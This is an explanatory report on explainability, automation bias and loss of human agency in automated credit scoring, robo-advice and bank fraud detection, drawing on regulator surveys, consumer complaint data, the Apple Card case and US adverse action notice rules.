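# Explainability, automation bias and loss of human agency in AI credit scoring, robo-advice and fraud detection

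## How lenders and investment apps decide automatically, and what can go wrong

Banks, lenders and investment firms make many of their decisions about individual customers by computer. A program collects facts about a person or transaction, a statistical model turns them into a number, and a rule turns the number into an action, such as granting a loan, buying a fund or blocking a payment. Lenders have worked this way for decades with simple points systems. Many firms now use machine learning instead, in which software finds patterns in past records without a person specifying the form of those patterns beforehand. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 firms, technology vendors and regulators around the world. Among the financial firms, 57% were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for modelling credit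 risk.

### A loan application

Suppose someone applies online for a £5,000 loan. The form asks about income, rent, employment and existing debts, and the lender adds a file from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing and repayment histories. Some lenders also use traces that applicants leave online, such as their operating system or email provider, which few applicants would expect to affect a loan. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026), an interview study with twenty finance professionals, cites work by Berg and colleagues (2020) showing that these traces could separate good borrowers from bad ones at least as well as bureau scores did.

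From the data the model estimates a probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to repay. Say it comes out at 16%. Lenders commonly convert the probability into a credit score, a number that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. Many scales work with odds. If 500 points stands for ten repayers to every defaulter, and each further 40 points doubles those odds, then

score = 500 + 40 × log₂(odds ÷ 10).

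An applicant with a 16% chance of default has odds of 84 to 16, or 5.25 to 1, and scores 463.

The lender then compares the score with its cutoff, the score below which it refuses. The cutoff is a business choice. If the lender expects to earn £400 on a loan that the customer repays and to lose £3,000 on one that goes bad, it breaks even at odds of 7.5 to 1, which is a default chance of just under 12%, or 483 points. The lender therefore refuses the applicant with 463 points, perhaps within seconds. The model estimates that 84 out of 100 such applicants would repay, so the refusal is not a prediction that this particular person will default. The lender turns all 100 away because it would lose more on the other 16 than it would earn on the 84. How much of this the lender must disclose depends on the law where the applicant lives.

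### A robo-advice account

A robo-adviser is a service that chooses and manages a client's investments automatically, usually based on answers to a questionnaire. A new client typically enters their age, income and savings, when they will need the money, and what they would do if their investments fell by a fifth. The service gives points for each answer and uses the total to place the client in one of a handful of risk categories, from cautious to adventurous. Each category has a preset portfolio, calculated with a formula that weighs expected return against risk. The portfolio for a middle category might be 60% shares and 40% bonds.

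After that, the client doesn't have to make any more decisions. Suppose the client has £10,000 in the 60/40 portfolio, and shares rise by a quarter while bonds stay flat. The account is then worth £11,500, and shares make up just over 65% of it. If the service tolerates a drift of no more than five percentage points, it sells £600 of shares and buys bonds with the proceeds. This automatic rebalancing keeps the account's risk roughly at the level set from the questionnaire.

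Automatic rebalancing also keeps a mistake in place. If a client misread the question about falling markets and was placed one category too high, every later rebalancing restores the wrong mix. Unlike the loan applicant, this client has no refusal or other single event to object to. They may find out only when markets drop and they lose more than they were prepared to.

### A card payment

When a customer taps a card, the bank has a moment to approve or decline the payment. A fraud model compares the amount, shop, place, device and time of day with the customer's earlier spending and with known fraud patterns to produce a fraud score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the bank blocks the payment or asks the customer to confirm it. The bank sets the threshold by weighing missed fraud against false positives, which are legitimate payments or customers flagged as fraudulent.

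A false positive can mean that a customer's card is declined at a hotel desk, and a run of alerts can lead the bank to freeze the whole account. Nobody has time to look at the payment before the system blocks it. If an employee examines the case at all, they do so after the customer has lost access to the money.

### The models that produce the numbers

The oldest tool in credit is the scorecard, which adds points for facts such as years in the same job, subtracts them for others such as a missed payment, and totals the result. Lenders usually obtain the points from logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results and converts the sum into a probability. A missed payment lowers every applicant's score by the same number of points, and anyone with the card can check the total by hand. The scorecard is therefore an interpretable model, which means it is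 simple enough that its own formula or rules serve as the explanation.

A small decision tree is also easy to follow. It is a sequence of yes-or-no questions (is income above £25,000? has the applicant missed a payment this year?) that ends in an estimate. Gradient-boosted trees are harder to follow. The software builds hundreds of small trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. A missed payment may count heavily against someone with a short credit history and hardly at all against someone with a long one. Its effect is spread across many trees, so a person who reads any one of them learns little about the total.

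Neural networks pass inputs through successive layers of simple calculations, with thousands or millions of adjustable weights, none of which means anything on its own. Transformers are the neural networks behind chatbots. Evite and colleagues describe fraud teams as typical users of complex models, because speed and coverage matter so much in fraud detection, while scorecards and small decision trees remain common in regulated lending because auditors can follow them. Investment firms also use language models to extract signals from news and company reports, and these signals can inform a robo-adviser's recommendations.

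The complicated models are common. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of reported AI uses, and transformers came next with 10%. Firms that use such models mostly add a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the fact for a model too complex to read directly. Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some explainability method, and 64% used Shapley values, which divide the credit or blame for a result among the inputs.

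### How much is automatic, and how well firms understand it

The same firms told the Bank of England that 55% of their AI uses involved some degree of automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the software could make a range of decisions alone but was designed to leave critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

These percentages count systems regardless of size, so a credit model that decides a million applications a year counts the same as a tool that sorts invoices. Retail banking made up just 11% of the reported uses. The figures therefore show that partial automation is common and full autonomy is rare, but not how many refused borrowers had a person look at their case.

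In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% said they understood them completely. Firms attributed their partial understanding largely to models bought from outside suppliers. Since 81% had explainability methods, the result suggests that a firm can have tools for generating explanations and still not understand its system very well.

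Dependence on suppliers has grown since. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the next survey in the series, drew responses from 196 firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a press report on the results, 86% of them used AI, up from 75% two years earlier, although the regulators caution that the two groups of firms differ. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Among respondents, 34% named limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them.

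The 2026 survey also covered AI agents, software that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions by staff, and 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within the coming year to approve customer outcomes, start payments or execute trades. The scoring models described above can automate decisions without an agent, so these figures don't show that people still decide most individual cases. For example, a lender can automatically refuse a loan using a scorecard from the 1990s and a fixed cutoff.

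### Three problems

Explainability is the extent to which a firm can tell a person, accurately and usefully, why a system produced a given result. What is useful depends on who is asking. Evite and colleagues observe that finance staff need enough explanation to write a file note or answer a regulator's question, but seldom need a model's inner mechanics. A refused applicant needs to know whether the lender had the facts right and what would have to change for approval.

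Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. It leads to over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when that advice is wrong. A reviewer who agrees with the model in 95 cases out of 100 may not be over-relying on it, because the model may have been right in all 95. A high rate of agreement is therefore a reason to look closer, but it proves little by itself.

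Over-reliance takes two forms in finance, and they call for different remedies. An employee may over-rely on a system when reviewing a decision about somebody else. The employee usually has a file to consult and the authority to overrule the system, and does not personally bear the loss if it is wrong. A customer may over-rely on advice about their own money, for example by staying in an unsuitable portfolio because the app recommended it. The customer bears any loss and often has no second opinion. Customers may also over-rely on fraud systems by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that a payment is safe.

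Human agency is a person's practical ability to understand, influence, refuse or reverse decisions about their own affairs. Delegating a decision to a machine does not by itself remove that ability. Someone who chooses a robo-adviser, roughly understands what it does and can leave without penalty exercises agency by delegating. Delegation becomes a problem when the person could not have refused it or can no longer undo the result.

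*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the main published catalogue of AI risks, lists these problems separately. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into 24 subdomains. One is "lack of transparency or interpretability", which the repository links to mistrust, difficulty holding anyone accountable and the inability to find and correct errors. Another, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers users who trust or depend on an AI system inappropriately. A third, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control.

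The distinction between over-reliance and loss of agency is useful in lending. A loan applicant who never uses the model, sees its output or trusts it cannot over-rely on it, but can still lose all say over the outcome. A firm that addresses only over-reliance, by training its reviewers and putting warnings in its app, does nothing directly for that applicant. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories overlap, and their definition of over-reliance mentions compromised autonomy. For example, a robo-advice client who stops thinking about their savings because the app seems to be taking care of them fits both categories.

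In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the same 24 risks over several rounds. The experts could read each other's reasoning and revise their ratings. The researchers distinguished AI users from "affected stakeholders", who include consumers and employees who are subject to AI decisions but may not use the system. The experts judged both groups highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and gave affected stakeholders only minimal to moderate responsibility for addressing most of them. They ranked finance among the most vulnerable sectors, mainly because of fraud, security weaknesses and system failures.

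Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity but 8th when the experts named the risks that worried them most. The severity scale partly explains the gap, since its top level stood for harms such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A wrongly refused loan or a badly chosen portfolio would barely count on that scale. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns that the scale did not fully capture, or that some risks outside their specialism stood out more to them.

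### How one problem feeds the next

Suppose the bureau file for the applicant with 463 points still lists a debt that the applicant paid off last year. Without that entry, the model would have put the chance of default at 9%, and the score would have been 501, above the cutoff of 483. The applicant asks for a review and encloses a letter from the old creditor confirming that the debt is settled.

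The reviewer's screen shows the score and the word "refuse", but not that the debt lowered the score or by how much, so the reviewer cannot tell how much the letter matters. To overrule the system, the reviewer would have to write a justification and answer for the loan if it went bad, whereas agreeing takes one click. So the reviewer agrees, and the lender's records show that a human confirmed the refusal.

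At this point the applicant has the right evidence but nobody who will reconsider the decision. The call centre can only repeat the result, and the reviewer has already deferred to it because it came without an explanation. That deference removed the applicant's one chance to influence the outcome. The lender won't discover the mistake either, because it made no loan and will never see the repayments that would have exposed it. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global industry survey, quotes the survey's warning that with more automation, "errors become harder to detect".

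In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 55% of financial firms named loss of human oversight among the leading AI risks. Regulators, firms and vendors disagree more about who should be responsible for a bad result. Among regulators, 38% would place primary responsibility on the regulated financial firm, compared with 18% of the industry and 16% of vendors. Firms and vendors most often prefer to decide case by case. If a lender bought its model from a vendor, the lender could then tell an applicant that the score came from the vendor, while the vendor could say that the lender chose the cutoff.

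## Finding out from customers what goes wrong

The lender in the last example had no way to notice its mistake, but the applicant knew on the first day that something was wrong. Similarly, a bank that wrongly freezes an account may not find out until the customer calls. Customers are an early source of evidence about automated decisions, and sometimes the only source when the error is a wrongful refusal. But they see the decision and not how the system reached it, so their reports need careful reading.

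### Who has knowingly met AI, and how they felt about it

For Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), the research organisation NORC surveyed a representative sample of 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025. The margin of error is about two percentage points. Six in ten respondents said they had personally encountered AI when dealing with a financial company. The table shows how common four kinds of encounter were. Its last three columns cover only the respondents who reported each kind.

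| Encounter with AI | Share of all adults | Felt positive | Felt negative | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service chatbot | 46% | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Fraud alert | 22% | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| Automated credit decision | 16% | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Investment advice | 7% | 40% | 25% | 35% |

Fraud alerts were the only kind of AI encounter that a majority liked. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones only for chatbots, and even then less than half of the answers were negative. Consumer Reports' own figures therefore don't support the claim in its written summary that most people who are aware of encountering AI in financial services report negative experiences.

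The credit group is only about 650 people (16% of the sample) and the investment group about 285 (7%), so the three-point gap between satisfied and dissatisfied credit applicants could easily be chance, and the investment figures could be off by six points or more. The published results also do not separate approved credit applicants from refused ones, so the near-even split may mostly reflect who got the loan.

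Respondents were warier when asked about hypothetical uses of AI. 20% would be at least somewhat comfortable with AI that approves or denies mortgage applications, and 46% would be very uncomfortable. 62% would be comfortable with AI that flags potential fraud and freezes accounts if needed, and 80% with AI that picks the fastest drive home. Regular users of AI chatbots were much more comfortable than other people with AI for driving directions, but barely more comfortable with it in financial situations.

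All the figures on encounters depend on what people noticed. A customer who receives a refusal letter usually cannot tell whether a neural network, a scorecard from the 1990s or an employee made the decision. In the survey, 16% were unsure whether they had encountered AI at all, and Consumer Reports thinks AI probably plays a larger part in people's finances than they realise.

People also make the opposite mistake of taking ordinary automation for AI. One per cent of respondents said they had used a financial service in which AI acted for them without following fixed rules, but when Consumer Reports read their descriptions, most were about automated features such as overdraft protection and scheduled transfers.

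### What people want when a decision goes against them

Nearly all respondents (92%) agreed that companies should tell them when AI is involved in a financial service, and 74% agreed strongly. Another part of the survey suggests that people want much the same from an AI's decision as from a person's. Consumer Reports asked respondents to imagine that a lender had denied them a loan and to pick the information they would want. They answered once for a decision made by AI and once for a decision made by people, in random order.

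The answers barely differed between decisions made by AI and those made by people. The most common choice in both cases was a list of all the factors and how much each one mattered (63% for AI, 61% for people). About half wanted a specific reason, such as "three late payments", and about half (48% for AI, 50% for people) wanted to know what they could do differently to get approved next time. Only 5% or 6% chose the decision with no explanation. A lender that gives good reasons for its manual refusals therefore already knows most of what its automated refusals should contain.

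If an AI system made an error that affected them, 48% of respondents (56% of those aged 60 and over) would want a human to review the decision, 47% would want a clear and detailed explanation of what went wrong, and 44% would want any necessary corrections. Most (77%) thought consumers should have a right to opt out of AI decisions on major financial matters. When asked what would increase their trust, 53% chose an opt-out, 51% independent audits and 50% a simple way to dispute or appeal. Fewer (33%) chose government oversight, although 57% said current laws do not adequately protect them. Another 35% were unsure about the laws, so these answers are better evidence of how protected people feel than of what the law provides.

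Respondents were even more cautious about AI agents. 74% would be uncomfortable with an agent that applied for a loan or credit card on their behalf without asking each time. Only 32% were comfortable with the most acceptable task, moving money between their own accounts to avoid fees. A quarter said nothing would make them comfortable. The features most likely to reassure respondents were being able to reach a human who could override or stop the agent (47%), approving each action beforehand (45%), full reimbursement for its mistakes (44%) and an easy way to undo what it did (43%). They put being able to stop or reverse the agent's actions somewhat ahead of a clear explanation of its decision (38%).

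### What people complain about

Surveys collect mild opinions as well as strong ones, while complaint records come only from people aggrieved enough to write in, so the two provide different information about the same systems.

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards complaints to financial companies and tracks the replies. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives a total of 6.6 million complaints for 2025, about twice as many as in 2024 and almost nineteen times as many as in 2019. Of these, 88% concerned credit or consumer reporting, which mainly covers the files that credit bureaus keep on people. The most common issue was incorrect information in a file. Many consumers who had already disputed an entry said the bureau simply took the word of the company that supplied it.

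Most of these complaints are about the data used in a credit decision, not the decision itself. They still matter for automated lending, because an old debt that the bureau has failed to clear will lower a score whatever model the lender uses. But the 88% does not measure how many people a credit model has treated badly.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also supervises about 700 state-chartered banks and investigates complaints against them. The types of complaint it receives differ sharply from the CFPB's. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *2024 Aggregate Consumer Complaint Data for Federal Reserve–Supervised Institutions*, staff closed 8,355 complaints in 2024. The largest category was restricted or blocked accounts, with 3,114 complaints (37%). Another 862 came from people who could not get their funds for other reasons, so nearly half of all complaints were about access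 to money. Just 8% were about credit reporting. Several customers described serious hardship when a long block kept them from their wages or benefits.

The two agencies' complaint lists differ mainly because the agencies oversee different companies. The CFPB takes complaints about the credit bureaus, and it received 5.1 million of these in 2025. The Federal Reserve's figures cover banks, and many of the complaints about blocked accounts involved prepaid cards and mobile banking. Neither list ranks the problems of American consumers in general.

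The complaints about blocked accounts and the survey in which most people liked fraud alerts can both be accurate, because they can reflect the experiences of different customers. Suppose a bank sends 1,000 alerts, of which 990 end with a customer tapping "yes, that was me" and 10 end with a frozen account. A survey would mostly reach customers in the first group, while the complaints would come from the second.

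Fewer than 1% of the Federal Reserve's complaint investigations found a legal violation or a bank error, but the other complaints may still have had merit. A bank can follow the rules while a customer waits weeks without learning why their account is blocked. Examiners can see more of this in a bank's own files than in a complaint.

Complaint volume is also a poor guide to harm. Checking and savings accounts made up under 2% of the CFPB's complaints in 2025 but accounted for $59.7 million of the $104.8 million that companies reported paying to complainants. The CFPB has not verified those amounts.

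Neither agency's published categories show whether a model made the decision. The CFPB sorts complaints by product and issue, and the Federal Reserve sorts them by topics such as "fraud/forgery". A machine-learning model, a fixed rule or an employee could have blocked a customer's account, so the complaint totals can't be used as a count of AI failures.

### How many of the complaints are real

Credit reporting complaints have increased, and there is disagreement about who is writing them. Credit repair firms charge customers for trying to remove negative entries from their credit files, and some send complaints in bulk. The CFPB attributes part of the increase to these firms, to social media influencers who encourage people to file complaints, and to AI tools that make it easy to submit duplicate and spurious ones. It says the volume makes genuine complaints harder to address.

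Mullins (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes subscription services that use bots and boilerplate letters to try to erase accurate credit history. He also argues that the CFPB's system inflates complaint numbers by mixing credit file disputes, which have a separate procedure under US law, with complaints about service. Smith, writing for the credit bureaus' trade association, adds that removing accurate information can hurt borrowers, who may then receive credit that does not fit their circumstances.

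The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, sees the same totals as evidence that the credit reporting system is broken. NCLC's *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026) cites a 2024 CFPB statement that only about 3% of credit reporting complaints were flagged as possibly submitted by an unauthorised third party.

The 2025 data do not show reliably how many complaints were abusive. Companies returned about 63,200 complaints as coming from an unauthorised third party and 469,800 as suspected fraud by the consumer, together about 9% of those the CFPB had forwarded. But one national credit bureau made more than 90% of the fraud returns. It may have received nearly all the fraud, but more plausibly it applied the label much more freely than other companies did. The labels can also miss abuse, since a credit repair firm may coach a real customer to submit the firm's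 template in their own name.

Outcomes are equally hard to interpret. Companies closed 40% of credit reporting complaints with non-monetary relief, such as correcting a file. This may mean that many files were wrong, or that bureaus facing millions of letters deleted accurate entries because checking them would have cost more. The share of bogus complaints is unknown, but it is probably well above the 3% that NCLC cites and well below what the industry implies.

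Complaints about everything else rose too, from roughly 200,000 in 2019 to about 830,000 in 2025. Mass filing about credit files may explain some of this increase, because the CFPB traces much of the recent growth in debt collection complaints to entries on credit reports. It less obviously explains complaints about bank accounts.

Comparisons with later years will be harder because on 4 February 2026 the CFPB began showing notices that people must accept before they can complain. According to NCLC's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, these appear for every kind of financial complaint, including mortgages and debt collection. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that complainants must also attest that they are telling the truth and supply identifying details. If the 2026 total falls, the new steps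 could have blocked bots, discouraged consumers from complaining, or both, so the fall would not show that credit files had become more accurate.

The public has also lost access to what complainants write. The CFPB used to publish many of their accounts, with the consumer's consent. In August 2026, the agency said it would stop because the accounts are one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Any complaint is one-sided, but the category "incorrect information on your report" reveals very little without the consumer's account of what happened. Jacobs (2026) points out in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers* that the narratives had informed several of ProPublica's investigations.

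### Narratives, reviews, forums and incident databases

Researchers had also been using the narratives. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) describes a model that reads a complaint and predicts whether the company will pay. Given one complaint that led to a payment and one that did not, the model rates the first as more likely to be paid about 78% of the time. The company's identity was a strong predictor, which may mean that some firms settle more readily than others or that their customers bring different problems. Either way, the amount a company pays out is an unreliable measure of how many mistakes it makes.

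App reviews reveal less about decisions. *Banking on Feedback* (2025), an analysis of mobile banking app reviews, found frustration with basic functions and new versions, and praise for ease of use. People review an app soon after using its login screen or transfer form, but a credit refusal or a badly chosen portfolio may not have its own screen.

Two much larger studies of user feedback concern AI products in general. *What Users Value and Critique* (Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) examined 894,000 reviews that mention AI features, from 292 apps in 14 categories, none of which is finance. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed Reddit posts about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, from 51 forums, none devoted to finance. It found that users raised explainability less often than unreliable answers. This finding can't be applied to lending, because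 refused borrowers, unlike chatbot users, often can't ask again or go elsewhere.

*How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), a study of instant-loan apps in India, describes a woman who was confident she was creditworthy when an app rejected her without an explanation. She blamed herself: "Maybe I made some mistake while typing." She also concluded that she shouldn't go around asking for money. People who blame themselves for a refusal have no reason to complain about it, so the least explained decisions may generate fewer complaints than slightly better explained ones.

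Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports and volunteers. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025) searched several of them in December 2024 for *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* and could not find a number of known failures in automated trading. Financial firms report such failures to their regulators in confidence. The study covers markets, not retail customers, and the new database the researchers propose would record only trades that move prices or volumes sharply, so it would not help someone refused a loan.

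In interviews for *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people in financial services described compliance teams that depend on news links shared informally. In the paper's survey, respondents from financial services reported more difficulty with monitoring than those from any other sector.

### The Apple Card

The best-known complaint about an automated credit decision concerned the Apple Card, which Apple and the issuing bank, Goldman Sachs, launched in August 2019. On 7 November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson posted on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times higher than his wife's. The couple had been married for a long time, filed joint tax returns, and lived in a state where spouses generally share ownership of what they earn. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023)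 reports that Hansson was told that nobody was authorised to share how the assessment worked, and that it was "just the algorithm".

Other customers reported similar experiences. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak had a limit ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets. His post, quoted in PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*, added that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction". Apple Card later raised the Hanssons' limit by hand. Two days after the first post, the New York State Department of Financial Services said it would investigate.

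Goldman Sachs replied that it did not collect or consider an applicant's gender or marital status. That could not settle the question, because a model can give women lower limits without using gender if it relies on something that differs between men and women on average, such as how long a person has held credit in their own name. But two spouses who share all their money can also have very different credit files, because credit bureaus keep a separate file for each person. A large gap between one husband and one wife could therefore have either explanation.

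The regulator published its findings in March 2021. Its staff had reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants and other witnesses, and analysed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. According to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021), they found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment (treating someone worse because of their sex) or of disparate impact (an apparently neutral practice that unjustifiably harms one group).

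But the regulator did criticise Goldman Sachs for poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency that undermined trust, according to MacRumors' *Investigation Clears Goldman Sachs of Apple Card Gender Bias* (2021). Finextra's *Probe into Apple Card finds no evidence of gender discrimination* reports that the regulator also thought the use of credit scoring and the laws against lending discrimination both needed modernising.

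Some critics rejected the result, including the journalist Liz O'Sullivan, whom Li and colleagues quote. O'Sullivan argued that the regulator's method fell far short of current standards for auditing algorithms and that the model would fail a proper test. O'Sullivan had no data showing that the model would fail, but was right that outside researchers could not check, because they had no access to the model or the applications.

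The tweets also could not have shown how often women received lower limits, because couples with equal limits had no reason to post. Li and colleagues collected 2,408 tweets and found that the vast majority of participants posted only once. Much of the evidence consisted of customers' accounts of their own experience. The regulator's 400,000 records included cases where nothing had gone wrong, but it opened the investigation only because the customers' stories had spread.

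### Sorting a complaint

The Apple Card complaints contained two claims, which much of the public argument confused. The first was that the system treated women worse, which takes data on many applicants to test. The second was that nobody could explain or correct a credit limit, which a firm can check from a single customer's file. A firm that reads complaints to find faults in its own systems can separate the two claims by working through each complaint in the following order.

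1. Identify the decision. The complaint should concern a refusal, a limit, a block, a trade or something similar. A crashed app or a rude employee belongs elsewhere, unless it stopped the customer from challenging a decision.
2. Write down what the customer asked for and what answer they received. Leave aside the customer's theory of the cause for the moment.
3. Choose a label. Use "no usable reason" if the customer could not have checked the firm's explanation or acted on it. Use "nobody would overrule the system" if the customer offered evidence against the result and staff let it stand without weighing that evidence. Use "no control" if the customer had no practical way to refuse, stop or reverse what the system did.
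4. If several labels fit, keep them all and mark which problem came first.
5. Look up how the decision was made and record it as automated, partly automated, manual or unknown. The customer's guess doesn't count.
6. Pass any claim of discrimination to someone who can compare outcomes across many customers, whatever label the complaint has received.

The following three complaints are invented for illustration. The first comes from a loan applicant: "Your email says I don't meet your lending criteria. I have rung twice and nobody can tell me which ones." This is an example of "no usable reason". The refusal may be correct, but the applicant cannot tell whether the lender had the right facts or what to change.

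The second is from a bank customer: "You blocked my account when I paid my builder. I took the invoice and my passport to the branch. The manager could see that it was genuine but said the computer had flagged it, so it had to stay blocked." This is a case of "nobody would overrule the system". The firm still has to find out whether the manager had the authority to lift the block. If she did, automation bias is the likely reason she deferred to the flag, and training might help. Training her would achieve nothing if she lacked that authority.

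The third is from a client of a robo-adviser: "In March the app moved my savings into a riskier mix. I found out from my statement. The only way to go back seems to be closing my account." This is "no control", because the client knows what happened and has not yet asked anyone to review it. A better explanation of the new portfolio would not let them leave it.

Two people should sort the same batch separately before either continues alone. Li and colleagues took a similar precaution when separating relevant tweets from irrelevant ones. Four coders worked through 500 tweets together, refined their definitions as they went, and checked how well they agreed before dividing up the next 700. If two complaint handlers often disagree about which complaints belong under "nobody would overrule the system", the files probably do not record what the reviewer looked at, and that omission is worth fixing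 in itself.

Complaint counts mean little until the firm divides them by the number of decisions. Forty complaints of "no usable reason" from 20,000 refused loans is 2 per 1,000, while thirty complaints of "nobody would overrule the system" from 1,500 frozen accounts is 20 per 1,000. The second problem deserves attention first, even though it produced fewer complaints.

Even a good rate leaves out customers who were refused or blocked and never complained, like the Indian applicant who thought she had mistyped something. The firm can call a random sample of these customers and ask what reason they think they were given, whether they tried to challenge the decision and, if not, what stopped them.

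## Establishing what a customer is entitled to be told

A firm that phones customers it has refused will learn which reasons they remember. To judge their answers, it has to know what they were entitled to be told, which depends on where they live.

Lenders in the United States must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whether the decision came from a clerk, a scorecard or a neural network, but no general federal rule requires them to have a person review it. Since 20 November 2026, EU law has entitled most refused borrowers to an explanation and a human review if their assessment was at least partly automated. The United Kingdom kept the EU's older, narrower rule after Brexit and loosened it in February 2026.

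### The American refusal notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals. The CFPB sets out the details in Regulation B and its official comments. A lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send a written adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender must send it within 30 days of receiving a completed application or of taking action against an existing account.

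The lender can put the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant of the right to request them. In the second case, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has another 30 to answer. Someone who applied on 1 January could still be waiting for a reason at the end of April without the lender having broken the law.

A lender can owe a customer a notice before the customer thinks they have applied. Many lenders' websites offer to check whether a visitor is likely to qualify. If the lender evaluates the visitor's details, decides not to approve the visitor and tells them so, it has refused an application and owes a notice. The requirements are lighter for some lenders and borrowers. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give its reasons orally, and a business applicant with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks.

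Under Regulation B, an automated lender cannot explain a decision by saying only that it followed its internal policies or that the applicant missed the qualifying score. A statement such as "You scored 463 and we require 483" would be insufficient even if it were true.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons in a lender's notice to relate to factors the lender actually scored. The lender cannot leave out a principal reason just because it sounds odd, so if the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the notice has to say so. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

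The comments also limit what the lender must disclose. It need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people can guess that their residence was too short, but "number of credit accounts" could mean too many or too few. Regulation B also does not require the lender to give the weight of each factor or advice on what to do differently, both of which many people in the Consumer Reports survey wanted.

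### Which reasons count as the principal ones

The comments describe two acceptable ways of picking reasons from a scorecard. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cutoff. In the other, it compares them with the average for all applicants. Under both methods, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

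The two methods can rank the same factors differently. Suppose an applicant gets 12 points for time in their current job and 40 for payment history. People who only just passed averaged 30 and 52, so the shortfalls are 18 and 12, and time in the job ranks first. All applicants together averaged 25 and 60, so the shortfalls are 13 and 20, and payment history ranks first. A lender with only two factors would probably list both, but if it has 20 factors and room for four, its choice of method can determine which ones the applicant hears about.

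Both methods assume that every factor has its own points. Gradient-boosted trees do not assign points to factors, so the lender must estimate how much each input contributed. The comments allow any method that gives results substantially similar to either one, but do not explain how a lender would show this for a model without points.

When software and staff share a decision, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score led to the refusal, the lender states factors used in the score. If the application passed scoring but an underwriter rejected it, the lender states what the underwriter considered. If the score neither approved nor refused the application and an underwriter then rejected it, the lender states reasons from both stages. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason.

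These rules make it harder for lenders to avoid explaining a decision by citing a human reviewer. The reviewer who clicked "agree" on the 463-point application considered only the score, so the lender would have to state the reasons for that score rather than say "Your application was reviewed by our team."

### When the problem is in the credit file

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when information from a credit bureau contributed to the refusal. Applicants are then entitled to a free copy of their credit report and can dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, the notice must generally also include the score, the range of possible scores, the date, the company that supplied the score, and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries was one of them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011).

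The key factors behind a bureau's score may not be the reasons for the lender's refusal. High card balances might have lowered the score, while the lender refused because of income, which a bureau score may not include. The CFPB's comments therefore state that listing the key factors does not satisfy the separate duty to give the lender's own reasons. Disclosing that the lender used a credit report is not enough either. A lender that refused because of overdue debts in the report has to give that as the reason.

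An applicant's rights can depend on how the lender obtained a record. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives the example of rental history. If the history came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. But if the applicant uploaded bank statements and the lender's software misread the rent payments, there is no outside company to name and no report to dispute.

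The American notice would help the applicant whose file still showed a settled debt. It would name the bureau and, if the debt was one of the main reasons for the decision, it would have to say so. The applicant could then get the report, find the entry and dispute it. But Regulation B only requires a contact who can supply the reasons, and that person does not have to reconsider the decision. Once the bureau has corrected the file, the applicant may have to apply again.

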